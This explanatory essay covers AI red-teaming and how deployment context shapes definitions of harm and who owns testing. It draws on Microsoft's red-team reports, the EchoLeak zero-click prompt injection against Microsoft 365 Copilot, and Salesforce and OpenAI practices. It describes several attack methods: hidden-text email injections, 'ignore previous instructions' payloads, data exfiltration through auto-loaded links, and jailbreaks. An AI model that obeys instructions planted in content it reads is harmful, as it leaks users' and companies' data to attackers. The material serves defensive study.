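# How Deployment Context Shapes What AI Red Teams Count as Harm and Who Is Responsible for the Testing

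## What red-teaming is and what must be decided before it starts

Red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system, as an attacker or an ordinary user might, to find harmful failures. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or hide a command in a web page to see whether an AI assistant obeys it. Or the tester might ask about a child's fever the way a worried parent would, and check the answer. AI companies red-team their models before release and often afterwards, as do some firms that build products on them.

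What counts as harmful and who should test for it both depend a good deal on the deployment context: the product the model is part of, its users, its purpose, the data and tools it can reach, and the law that applies. A tester who would spot a stolen file at once may not notice that a summary of a patient's record is dangerous.

### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming began as a military exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the colour to American Cold War exercises, in which the enemy was the Soviet Union. In both accounts, an army had some of its own people play the enemy and look for weak points in its plan. The defenders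 were the blue team, and that name is still used for the staff who defend or repair the system that a red team tests.

Computer security adopted the method in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified systems. Failure was fairly easy to recognise because the team either got into the system or did not, but what counted as a failure still depended on a policy. Security specialists define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten, so opening a file is not a break-in unless a policy restricts who may open it.

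Much of *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events, explains how "failure" came to cover more than break-ins. In the 2010s, social media companies learned that harassment, disinformation and extremism could do great damage on a platform that nobody had hacked. Generative AI added to the problem because the company's own model now writes the text. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that this calls for a higher standard, since people may take the output as the company speaking.

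Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 that looked for offensive and false output as well as security holes. In 2022 Anthropic paid crowdworkers to make a chatbot "behave badly" and let them decide what counted as bad. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested models from eight developers for 21 kinds of failure, including bias and factual error. Two months later a US executive order, no longer in force, named "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that red teams should find. Some security specialists still say such work should not be called red teaming, and people still disagree about whether security teams should be responsible for it.

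### Two kinds of harm, two levels of testing

Security harm is harm to data, accounts or computer systems, such as theft of files or unauthorised access. Content harm comes from a model's output, such as dangerous advice, abuse or stereotypes. Companies apply this distinction when they write the rules of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting faults. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety and abuse problems, separate from its existing one for security, and said it would accept reports that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. However, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a jailbreak (an input written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse) earns nothing if the only result is rude language. The two bounty teams sort the reports together, and either team may handle a given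 report.

Google drew the line elsewhere. Its October 2025 AI bug bounty excluded prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, though the company still encouraged researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email, which the model then follows. Treating prompt injection as a content problem seems odd if the hidden instruction leads to the theft of a document, but reasonable if the model can only print a silly sentence.

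A second distinction often gets confused with this one. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for preventing unintended failures and "security" for preventing deliberate attacks. Both failures and attacks can produce harmful text or damage data. A schoolboy who gets a chatbot to write abuse about a classmate is deliberately causing content harm, while an AI agent that misreads a request and deletes a folder damages data without any attacker being involved.

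This is why testers need a threat model, a statement of who might cause the harm, by what route, and with what result (Microsoft has published a general one). Ordinary users are the hardest to include in it because people who set out to break a product do not behave like people who want something from it. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Another disliked calling content tests red-teaming because the word implies that the company's users are the adversary.

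Testers also have to choose between model-level testing, which covers the model alone, and system-level testing, which covers the whole product with its filters, data and tools. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* for testing the whole product, because attackers target the weakest part, whether or not it is AI. Testers cannot infer one result from the other, since components that are safe individually can combine into a vulnerable system, and good enough controls can keep a system secure even if its model is not.

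Published red-teaming work rarely covers both AI components and the ordinary software around them. Sinha and colleagues draw on a survey of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. All of the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported exploiting the ordinary software around the model. None of the cybersecurity papers described attacks on an AI component. The survey covers only publications, and company teams may do more in private than they publish.

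### One model in three products

In a hypothetical example, three firms license the same language model. One builds a writing aid for novelists, another a tool that summarises patient records for hospital doctors, and the third an agent that reads, sorts and sends email.

| | Fiction-writing aid | Patient-record summariser | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be hurt | The writer, if young or in distress; real people who appear in a story; strangers, if a story contains working instructions for a weapon | The patient, who never sees the tool | The owner of the mailbox, the owner's employer, and everyone who has written to them |
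| Who triggers the failure | The writer, in good faith or with fiction as a cover | Usually nobody on purpose: a doctor asks for a summary of a long record | An outsider who sends one email and never logs in |
| What counts as a failure | Usable instructions for real harm, or sexual content about children; a bloody murder is the product doing its job | A missing allergy, a wrong dose, an invented diagnosis | Any message, deletion or transfer that the owner did not authorise |
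| Who is able to fix it | Policy staff, who can redraw the rule; the model's developer, who can retrain the model | The product team, which can show the source beside each statement; the hospital, which can require a check | Engineers who control the agent's permissions and can make it ask before sending |

Suppose the model sometimes treats a sentence in the text it is reading as an order. This fault is realistic because language models receive their instructions and their working material through the same channel. In the writing aid, a villain in chapter nine says "burn the letters and never speak of them again", and the model leaves the letters out of the synopsis. The novelist is annoyed and tries again. In the hospital, a note from years ago says "disregard allergy list above", referring to a list that a nurse has since corrected, and the summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy.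 In the mailbox, a stranger's message ends with a request for the latest invoices, hidden in white text on a white background, and the agent sends them.

A test of the model alone would give all three cases the same score. Suppose the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced the harmful result, is 5 per cent. That rate is acceptable for the novelist but not for the owner of the mailbox, because an attacker can keep sending emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty emails works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. In the hospital, nobody is attacking the system, so the risk depends on how many records contain such a note, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

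The risk surface, meaning all the ways a product can cause harm or be made to cause it, depends more on the product than on the model. The expertise needed to recognize a failure also depends on the product. A practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues joked that nobody pays a fortune for a medical AI system to make it swear. The worry is that it will give wrong advice, and the developer needs doctors to catch that.

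### The four jobs in "ownership"

Red-teaming involves at least four jobs: defining harm, running the tests, fixing the faults, and deciding on release. People who ask which team owns red-teaming treat these as one job.

Companies divide these responsibilities in different ways, but a rough pattern is common. A product team decides what a feature is for, makes most of the fixes to the system around the model and usually decides whether to launch. Security staff test for intrusion and theft and are used to tracking a fault until someone fixes it. Policy staff, often working with lawyers, write the rules on what the model may say. Gillespie and colleagues note that company red-teamers may also sit in responsible-AI groups, trust-and-safety divisions, or legal and compliance departments.

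In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six public exercises, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, along with 104 research papers. They found no consensus on what red-teaming was, what it should cover or what would count as success. Broad instructions to find "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones, and they led testers short of time to keep returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. The paper proposed questions to settle in advance, including which threat model applies, why one vulnerability should take priority over another, and how much risk is acceptable. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and still found wide variation in how harm was defined, from no statement of harm to full taxonomies with criteria for each category.

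Gillespie and colleagues argue that choosing which harms to look for means choosing whose values count, which they think is a deeper problem than missing paperwork. AI companies readily say that their models will produce harmful content but much more rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. The essay compares them to early social media platforms, which asked their own engineers to decide what to remove, sometimes by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Those engineers did not resemble the platforms' users, and they often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. The argument is by analogy, and the essay contains no new evidence from inside red teams, which outsiders have had little chance to study. But it is easy to see how unrepresentative staff could miss harms to other people, and AI companies have no obvious protection against this.

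Even harms whose definition people agree on can depend on context. Feffer and colleagues separate risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, from those on which they agree, such as leaks of private data. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. They thought agreed risks deserved more attention because those harms are unacceptable in any context. That claim is too strong, because their examples include writing phishing messages, which a company may legitimately want for training staff to spot phishing. Context also matters for private data, since the email agent's sending an invoice to an outside address can be routine work or a breach, depending on who asked.

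Another response, from Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, is to prioritise testing against clear product safety specifications over abstract social biases or ethical principles. For the patient-record tool this is surely right, because a tester can check a specification such as "omits no recorded allergy". But someone has to write the specification, and for the writing aid that person must make a value judgement before testing starts about whether a sex scene between adults is a failure. Such judgements also vary with the institution. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts commercial developers, who may care most about product safety, with national security bodies, which may look mostly for society-wide harm.

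Majumdar and colleagues propose that teams drawn from several functions do the testing. Engineers would probe the model, policy experts would look for conflicts with regulation, ethicists would examine the values at stake, and specialists in the field would judge what would happen in real use. The team would start before development by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do, so it would help define harm as well as find it. They base their argument on the history of military and security red-teaming. They report no trial comparing a mixed team with a specialist one, and they concede that coordination would be hard. Still, the three products above give some reason to believe them, since no single profession would catch all the failures in the table.

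The repairs a firm can make depend on its access to the model. Only someone with access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it. A firm that rents access can change only its own instructions, filters and permissions. These controls matter more than they would in ordinary software. A small code change often fixes a flaw there, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out. For example, the makers of the email agent can stop it from sending attachments without the owner's approval, even though they may never be able to stop the model from obeying strangers.

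The last thing to decide is how the findings will affect release. All six exercises in the 2024 review found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Six public cases are a small sample, and a company that shelves a model may never announce it. Feffer and colleagues nonetheless see a structural problem. They argue that an internal team may never recommend blocking a launch because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to stop the launch. A mixed team has the same problem. Its doctor can say that the patient-record tool is unsafe, but whether that stops the launch depends on what the company agreed before testing began.

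## Microsoft: one central red team for more than 100 products

Microsoft is a useful first case because a single group, the AI Red Team, tests its riskiest AI products, whatever they are for. If the same people look for different harms in an image generator and an email assistant, the difference probably comes from the products.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team ran between 2021 and October 2024, covering more than 100 products. Some of these products were models alone, and others were assistants, plug-ins and apps that contained a model. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, but content harms have taken up more of its time since. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the team ran 67 operations in 2024, so unless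 the two documents count operations differently, well over half of those described in the paper took place that year.

### The threat model

The team describes every operation in the same five parts. The system is the end-to-end model or product under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are what the testers do, which the team records at three levels of detail: the stage of the attack (such as reconnaissance), the method (such as a jailbreak), and the exact steps needed to repeat it. The weakness is the fault that lets the attempt succeed. The impact is the harm that follows.

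Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. The system is the email assistant, the actor is the scammer and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is that the model follows instructions in text it was only meant to summarise. The impact depends on the link, which might lead to data theft or install malware.

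The actor in this scheme can be hostile, such as a scammer, or someone who only wants help, and the team tests both cases. The scheme doesn't explain how to test on behalf of ordinary users, but including them as possible actors makes testers less likely to overlook them.

Although the impact comes last in the scheme, the testers start with it. They ask what harm could happen in the real world, then work backwards to how someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from an attack. In the email assistant example, a tester who starts from "an outsider reads the owner's mail" has to ask who can put text in front of the model, what the model can open, and how anything it finds could leave the mailbox. Starting from a favourite jailbreak may well get the assistant to swear, which shows that the jailbreak works but is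 little evidence of whether an outsider could read the mail.

Serious harm can take several steps to produce. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to identify an application's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract users' private data. Testers who scored each step separately might have dismissed the first, which made the theft possible, because a list of function names looks harmless by itself.

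### What the system can do and where it is applied

A team cannot test for every impact it can imagine, so Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the list by asking what the system can do and where it is applied.

The first question rules out some attacks because the model is too weak for them. For example, a large model may understand and comply with a forbidden request written in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may be unable to decode the request, in which case testing it this way wastes time. A small model may also have only rudimentary knowledge of weapons, which would make tests for that knowledge similarly unhelpful. But greater capability can also make a model more vulnerable. When the team tested Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models, the larger members were generally better at following instructions. That made them more helpful, but it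 may also have made them easier to jailbreak, because a jailbreak works by giving the model instructions.

These exemptions expire when the model changes. Microsoft noticed in 2024 that more product teams were upgrading the models in their existing applications. A test plan that skipped base64 because the old model could not read it would be wrong for the new one, even if the product looked the same to users.

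To show why the second question matters, the paper compares a creative writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records, both running on the same model. It says the medical tool clearly poses much greater downstream risk. This seems right as a guide to how a busy team should prioritise its time. But it only ranks the two products by risk, and testers also need to know what a failure looks like in each.

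Smart Impression, for example, is a Microsoft feature that drafts the "impression" of a radiology report, the part that summarizes the significant findings for the patient's doctors. Its developers worried most about statements that the radiologist's findings did not support. They worked with practising radiologists to track specific discrepancies, such as a finding that appeared nowhere else in the report or one that was missing its location in the body.

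Tori Westerhoff, a director of the red team, said in an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the team adapts its tests to a product's access to systems and data, and also to how much people trust it. Trust matters because if two products give the same wrong answer about a drug, the one that people believe will do more damage.

The country where a model is used also matters. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over "surprisingly well" even though the developers had used only English in the later stage of training, which teaches refusal. This does not show that a list of harms drawn up in one country suits another. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that testers will have to redefine harms for different political and cultural settings, but leave open how to do it.

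### A distressed user, a secretary and a video file

The paper includes five case studies, each in the five-part form. Three of them have very little in common apart from the form.

| | Chatbot | Image generator | Video-processing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A user in distress | An average user | An attacker |
| What the testers did | Held long conversations as someone grieving, seeking mental-health advice or intending self-harm | Ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people by hand | Scanned the services behind the tool, then sent it a specially made file |
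| Weakness | Poor safety training | Bias in the model | An outdated software component |
| Harm | Damage to the user's mental health | Pictures that may reinforce gender stereotypes | Unauthorised access to internal resources |
| Remedy in the paper | None yet; guidelines for testers in preparation | None | A newer version of the component, kept apart from the network |

The hard part of testing the chatbot was judging its answers. A reply to a grieving person can be kind but unwise, and training in computer security doesn't help a tester recognize this. The red team was therefore writing guidelines with Microsoft's researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines were to describe the scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort possible harms to the user by severity. Testing had begun before they were finished, so the testers' definition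 of harm was still incomplete.

The form comes from computer security and fits this case badly. Under "tactic" the testers entered "Defense Evasion", with role-playing as the technique, but a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is not evading any defence. The label does no harm in a table, though it shows how a security team using its usual vocabulary can describe a user who needs help as an intruder.

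The image generator raises a different difficulty, because the harm lies in proportions across many pictures. The testers wrote prompts that left gender open, such as "Secretary talking to boss in a conference room". A single picture of a female secretary with a male boss is unobjectionable, so they ran each prompt 50 times to see how often each gender appeared in each role.

Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong bias but not a mild one. If a model drew the secretary as a woman half the time, about 97% of batches of 50 would contain between 18 and 32 women. Finding 45 women would therefore be strong evidence of bias, but finding 30 would be very weak evidence. The paper prints four representative pictures and no counts, so readers cannot tell how large the bias was.

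It is also unclear what a repaired model should draw. It could show secretaries as women half the time, or match the actual share of women among secretaries, which varies by country. Choosing between these policies is not a technical decision, though a programmer can implement either one.

The video tool is the most conventional of the three. It relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, with a flaw that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal systems that the attacker cannot reach directly. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The attack exploited no weakness in the AI model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. Sinha and colleagues found no attack like this in the AI red-teaming papers they surveyed.

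Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why content harms are harder to handle than a flaw like this one. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work. They may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful, and need a detailed policy to settle it. Traditional security flaws are usually repeatable and easy to explain and rate for severity.

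The word "traditional" matters because security attacks on an AI model can also give inconsistent results. A prompt injection that steals a document may work one day and fail the next for reasons nobody can explain, even though everyone will agree that the theft is bad. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from the model, whether the harm involves security or content. Only the disagreement over what counts as harmful is mainly specific to content.

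The paper reports a repair for only one of its five case studies, the video tool. Microsoft may have fixed the other faults too, but the difference would make sense if a security flaw has a known fix and someone responsible for making it, while people disagree about how to fix a biased image generator.

### Why the innocent user's case is "probably worse"

Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is "probably worse" for a chatbot to produce an abusive paragraph for someone who asked an ordinary question than to produce the same paragraph for someone who spent an hour tricking it. They give little argument for this beyond the complaint that most safety researchers assume hostile intent and overlook how systems fail by accident.

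A harmful output is arguably more serious when it follows an ordinary question than when an attacker uses a trick to get it. The attacker wanted the output and knew what was coming, while the ordinary user did not and may be the person it hurts. More people may also see it, because it can reach anyone who asks the question, and a popular product may answer that question thousands of times a day. The failure should also worry the developer more, because the safeguards failed when nobody was trying to bypass them.

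This reasoning works best when the person reading the output is also the victim. It works much less well for instructions that help to make a weapon, because an innocent user who stumbles on them will likely close the window, while an attacker who extracts them may kill people who never used the product. The word "probably" in the original sentence leaves room for such cases, but a team that treated that sentence as a general rule would set the wrong priorities for them.

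Microsoft's own incident record is weak evidence against the paper's view. Microsoft reported that every event in 2024 serious enough to count as an incident involved people trying to misuse a product or get round its security, and that none came from a malfunction or benign use. Attackers may do most of the damage, but the record may also reflect how the company hears about damage. It lists automated detection, a reporting portal for researchers, and reports from employees as its channels for detecting possible incidents. Product teams must also collect feedback from users, but a user whose low mood a chatbot has made worse may not know that there is anything to report, and no single user can see that an image generator nearly always draws secretaries as women.

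### Who defines, tests and fixes

Who defines harm depends on the kind of harm. For security, the red team can rely largely on public catalogues of attacks, such as data theft, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. For content, it works with the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI policy, to define categories such as hate speech and self-harm. These categories follow the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI.

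When a model gains an ability that no existing test covers, the testers also explore what someone could do with it and help define the new harm. In one such operation, they built a working prototype of an automated telephone scammer by jailbreaking a model, giving it a set of persuasion techniques and connecting it to speech software. According to Microsoft, red-teaming findings help prompt the Office of Responsible AI to write new policy.

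Product teams also help define what counts as harm. For the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, the development teams chose explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Gender stereotypes, which the earlier case study covered, are not on that list, although Microsoft includes "fair representation of people" among the subjects of its central benchmarks. A development team also decided how much harm to tolerate. For child safety, it made the filter stricter and accepted that this would block some innocent pictures.

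Most of the testing happens outside the central team. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary international scheme, describes how the work is divided. The AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, manually tests whatever the company classes as high risk. The developers of other products generally test their own work, so the testers belong to the team that wants to launch the product. Reviewers check the results before launch. In 2024 the central team ran 67 operations, while product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for review before release. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an operation may cover several products and a case may be a small update, but the central team can have tested only a small share of Microsoft's AI products.

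The red team tries to make up for this by sharing its tools, including PyRIT, a free program that generates attacks and scores the results. The limits of automatic scoring also depend on the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where they have needed specialists.

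Separate partner teams run the safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a standard way of scoring the answers. Companies can use benchmarks to compare models on known harms. Microsoft keeps this work apart from red-teaming because benchmarks can't reveal harms that nobody thought to include and don't account for where a product will be used.

The product teams fix the problems the red team finds. Westerhoff compared the red team to an "indicator light" and the product developers to the mechanic, helped by security staff who build protections for many products at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the red team's task is only to identify risks, and that the product teams have the resources to reduce them.

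When someone outside Microsoft reports a vulnerability that meets the company's threshold, the product team fixes it and the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports, verifies the fix. When an employee finds a vulnerability, the report goes straight to the product team, which decides whether it meets the threshold and, if so, fixes it. Microsoft doesn't mention anyone outside the team verifying that fix, though this may happen in practice. If it doesn't, the product team both judges the seriousness of a flaw in its own product and checks its own fix.

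The best-documented fix for a content harm concerns Phi-4-multimodal, a small model that accepts speech. Red-teamers found that in 27 per cent of test prompts it guessed personal traits, such as personality or country of origin, from the speaker's voice. The developers added a system message, a standing instruction that accompanies every request, telling the model not to do this, and the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. Because the instruction is added at deployment, the model itself still has the fault. Microsoft released the Phi-4 models openly, so a firm that builds a product on this one can leave the instruction out.

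### Who can stop a release

Microsoft has published nothing that gives the red team a veto over releases. The team informs senior executives and hands its findings to the product teams. The power to stop a release belongs to others, who vary by product.

The clearest rules cover the company's most capable models. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff rate how much a model could help with threats such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks. If the rating is high or critical, they must reduce it to medium or low before release. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint, then make the final decision. The company promises that if it cannot reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

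The framework leaves out most of the harms in the case studies above. Microsoft hands risks that depend heavily on use, location and local law to its wider governance programme, and expects whoever builds a product on the model to deal with remaining problems such as bias. Top executives decide on dangers that a model would bring to any product, leaving the rest to people closer to the product.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review covers products that could affect a person's legal status or opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and they can impose requirements beyond the normal rules. The developers of Smart Impression had to meet such requirements. As a result, the feature stays off until a radiologist asks for it and cannot put a draft into a patient's record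 without the radiologist's approval. Microsoft forbids some uses outright, including those that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

For everything else, the product team takes its plans to experts from the company's responsible-AI staff, who add recommendations and requirements. Microsoft does not say who decides if they disagree. A vice-president in each division is responsible for following the policies, so the organisation chart suggests that the division probably decides, as long as it meets the central requirements.

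Microsoft's testing and review grew between its 2025 and 2026 transparency reports. The red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50 per cent more than the year before. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 sensitive uses. Over 30 per cent of the sensitive uses involved agents or similar autonomy. Microsoft also hired more outside help: ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological weapons.

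Microsoft rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard so that some requirements apply to every product of a given type and others only in certain scenarios, such as agents. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and a tool directs them to the relevant rules. Deployment context, which the red team used to work out for each operation, now partly determines which rules apply before testing begins. This should make the process more consistent, but a wrong answer could send a product to the wrong rules, so Microsoft has added quality checks.

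One of the new scenarios covers the kind of conversation with distressed users that the red team was testing. In January 2025 the team had draft guidelines for such cases. By 2026 Microsoft had a Sensitive Interactions Policy for products that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires developers to keep the product from behaving too much like a person and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young users.

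The same review process led to different concerns and safeguards for two products from 2026. Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. The Sensitive Uses team, working with the red team, listed its main risks as jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and unreliable behaviour. The developers made it ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission in the original request. Copilot Health uses a person's health records to help answer their medical questions. The reviewers and the product team worried about poor sources and missing information, as when someone asks about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long flight. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluated it, and the developers made it ask follow-up questions. The differences probably come from the products, since the company and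 the review process were the same.

Cowork, Health and Smart Impression were all released in stages, Cowork to an early-access programme and Health to selected American adults. Every case study of a release in the two transparency reports ends with the product reaching users. The reviews changed who gets the product, what it must ask first and which features start switched off. Like the public exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, Microsoft's reports contain no example of a review preventing a release, though the company may not publicise the products it cancels.

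Microsoft also omits more basic figures. It publishes how many operations the red team ran, but not how many faults it found, what share the product teams fixed, how long the fixes took, or how often a manager overruled a finding and launched anyway. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the team's warnings change products or are ignored. The case studies do not settle this because Microsoft chose them.

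The closest thing to such a record covers a different set of faults, those reported to the Security Response Center. The center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28 per cent of its cases that year as "not a vulnerability" and a further 7.4 per cent as "not a safety harm". So in more than a third of the cases, somebody reported what they thought was a fault, but it didn't meet the company's definitions.

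## Workplace assistants and agents: when harm is treated as a security flaw

In January 2025, the Security Response Center received a report that did meet Microsoft's definitions. It came from Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, and concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs. Aim Labs had found that a stranger could extract a company's data through Copilot by sending one email to an employee. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the flaw EchoLeak and said that Aim Labs had sent Microsoft several versions of the attack.

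### How a stranger's email could leak company data

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, mainly from Aim Labs' account. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for an AI system. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, retrieves the attacker's email along with everything else that seems relevant, and gives it all to the model as one body of text. The model follows the attacker's instructions and puts confidential information into a web address inside its answer. The employee's program automatically loads that address as it would a picture, which sends the information to the attacker. The employee clicks on nothing (hence "zero-click") and sees at most what looks like a broken image.

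Microsoft's defences included a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved websites. Aim Labs got round all of them. The last two controlled links and web addresses, so someone testing the model alone would have missed the gaps in them, while someone testing only the web software would have had little reason to expect the assistant to write the dangerous link.

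EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in a shared catalogue of publicly disclosed software flaws. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft, whose product had the flaw, scored it 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US standards institute NIST scored it 7.5 ("high"). They used the same formula and agreed on most of the inputs, including that the attack worked over a network, was easy, and needed no login or action from the victim. But Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data, and NIST disagreed on both points.

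The formula covers three kinds of damage: someone reads data they shouldn't, changes it, or makes it unavailable. EchoLeak fits easily. But if an assistant encourages an employee with an eating disorder to skip meals, nobody has read, changed or blocked any data, so all three inputs are "none" and the score is zero. A security team that ranks its work by this score also adopts its definition of harm, perhaps without noticing.

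Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, beginning by April 2025 and finishing in May, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral call the patches an emergency measure, though the full fix came about four months after the flaw was reported. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers, so Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from a product in use is true only of a demonstration.

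The reported changes included stripping some links and images from incoming material and letting organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Reddy and Gujral point out that the second change makes the assistant less useful. If Copilot ignores outside email, it can't tell a buyer which supplier made the cheapest offer. So even here, where the harm was agreed and it was obvious who should fix it, someone had to decide how much usefulness to give up.

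### The third party in the threat model

The threat model for an ordinary chatbot can often cover just two parties, the company and the user, because the person who jailbreaks it types the attack and reads the result. An assistant that reads email adds a third party, whoever wrote what the model reads. In Reddy and Gujral's threat model for EchoLeak, the attacker has no account and can't query Copilot, and can only send messages to the organisation. The victim only has to use Copilot normally at work.

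Testers who sort their cases into hostile users and innocent users will have trouble placing a poisoned email, because the attack occurs when an innocent user makes an ordinary request. A tester has to play both attacker and user, writing the email and then asking the sort of question that would lead the assistant to read it.

Mail, files and tools each add a different risk. Mail lets anyone who knows an address put text in front of the model. Files give the attacker something worth stealing. Tools let the model act, so the attacker can aim for a payment or a deletion as well as a leak. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack had to go through a web address instead. An agent with permission to send messages might have made that step unnecessary. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that its browser agent, which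 can click and type as its user does, becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more helpful.

The third party also makes harm harder to define. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an attacker uses a jailbreak to make a model say something severely unsafe, but can use a prompt injection to cause any behaviour the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. A fixed list of forbidden outputs is therefore of little use. The paper adds that past automated methods struggled with prompt injection because no single grader could cover everything an attacker might want.

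### Salesforce and the trustworthy user

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to manage sales and customer records. Its article *AI Red Teaming*, which is undated but seems to come from 2024, describes the company's users as mostly legitimate, logged-in people who are "unlikely to be malicious attackers".

The failures it describes are correspondingly mundane. An employee asks about "Acme Kinc" instead of "Acme Inc." and gets a misleading answer. A marketer asks for a list of people likely to buy sneakers, and the model picks them by age or sex instead of by what they have bought or looked at. The company says "the problem there is the system, not the user."

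Salesforce's Responsible AI & Technology team does most of this testing, looking for deliberate attacks as well as honest mistakes. Testers sometimes choose their own risks, and sometimes work through one category, such as political bias, or play an assigned character. The team also generates thousands of random variations on attacks that have worked. The security team runs a bug bounty, in which outsiders try to break in. For two products, a coding assistant and a research model, Salesforce hired outside experts who mainly tried to get them to produce biased or toxic code.

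Salesforce is probably right to trust its users, who have jobs to lose, but that doesn't mean its products face few attackers. Sales databases are full of text that outsiders wrote, such as enquiries, complaints and email threads, and a model may process any of it. The users in the EchoLeak attack were also legitimate and logged in. Salesforce does test for prompt injection, so it hasn't overlooked the danger.

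The article also doesn't identify who does two of the four jobs. Before a launch, Salesforce weighs its test results against its values, its reputation, its promises to customers and the severity of the possible harm, but it doesn't say who does the weighing or who fixes the problems testers find.

### GPT-Red: an automated attacker

OpenAI uses a model to do much of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal-only system that writes prompt injections, checks how the target model responds, and tries again. OpenAI says it built the system because human testers find good attacks but work too slowly to produce nearly enough of them to train a model on.

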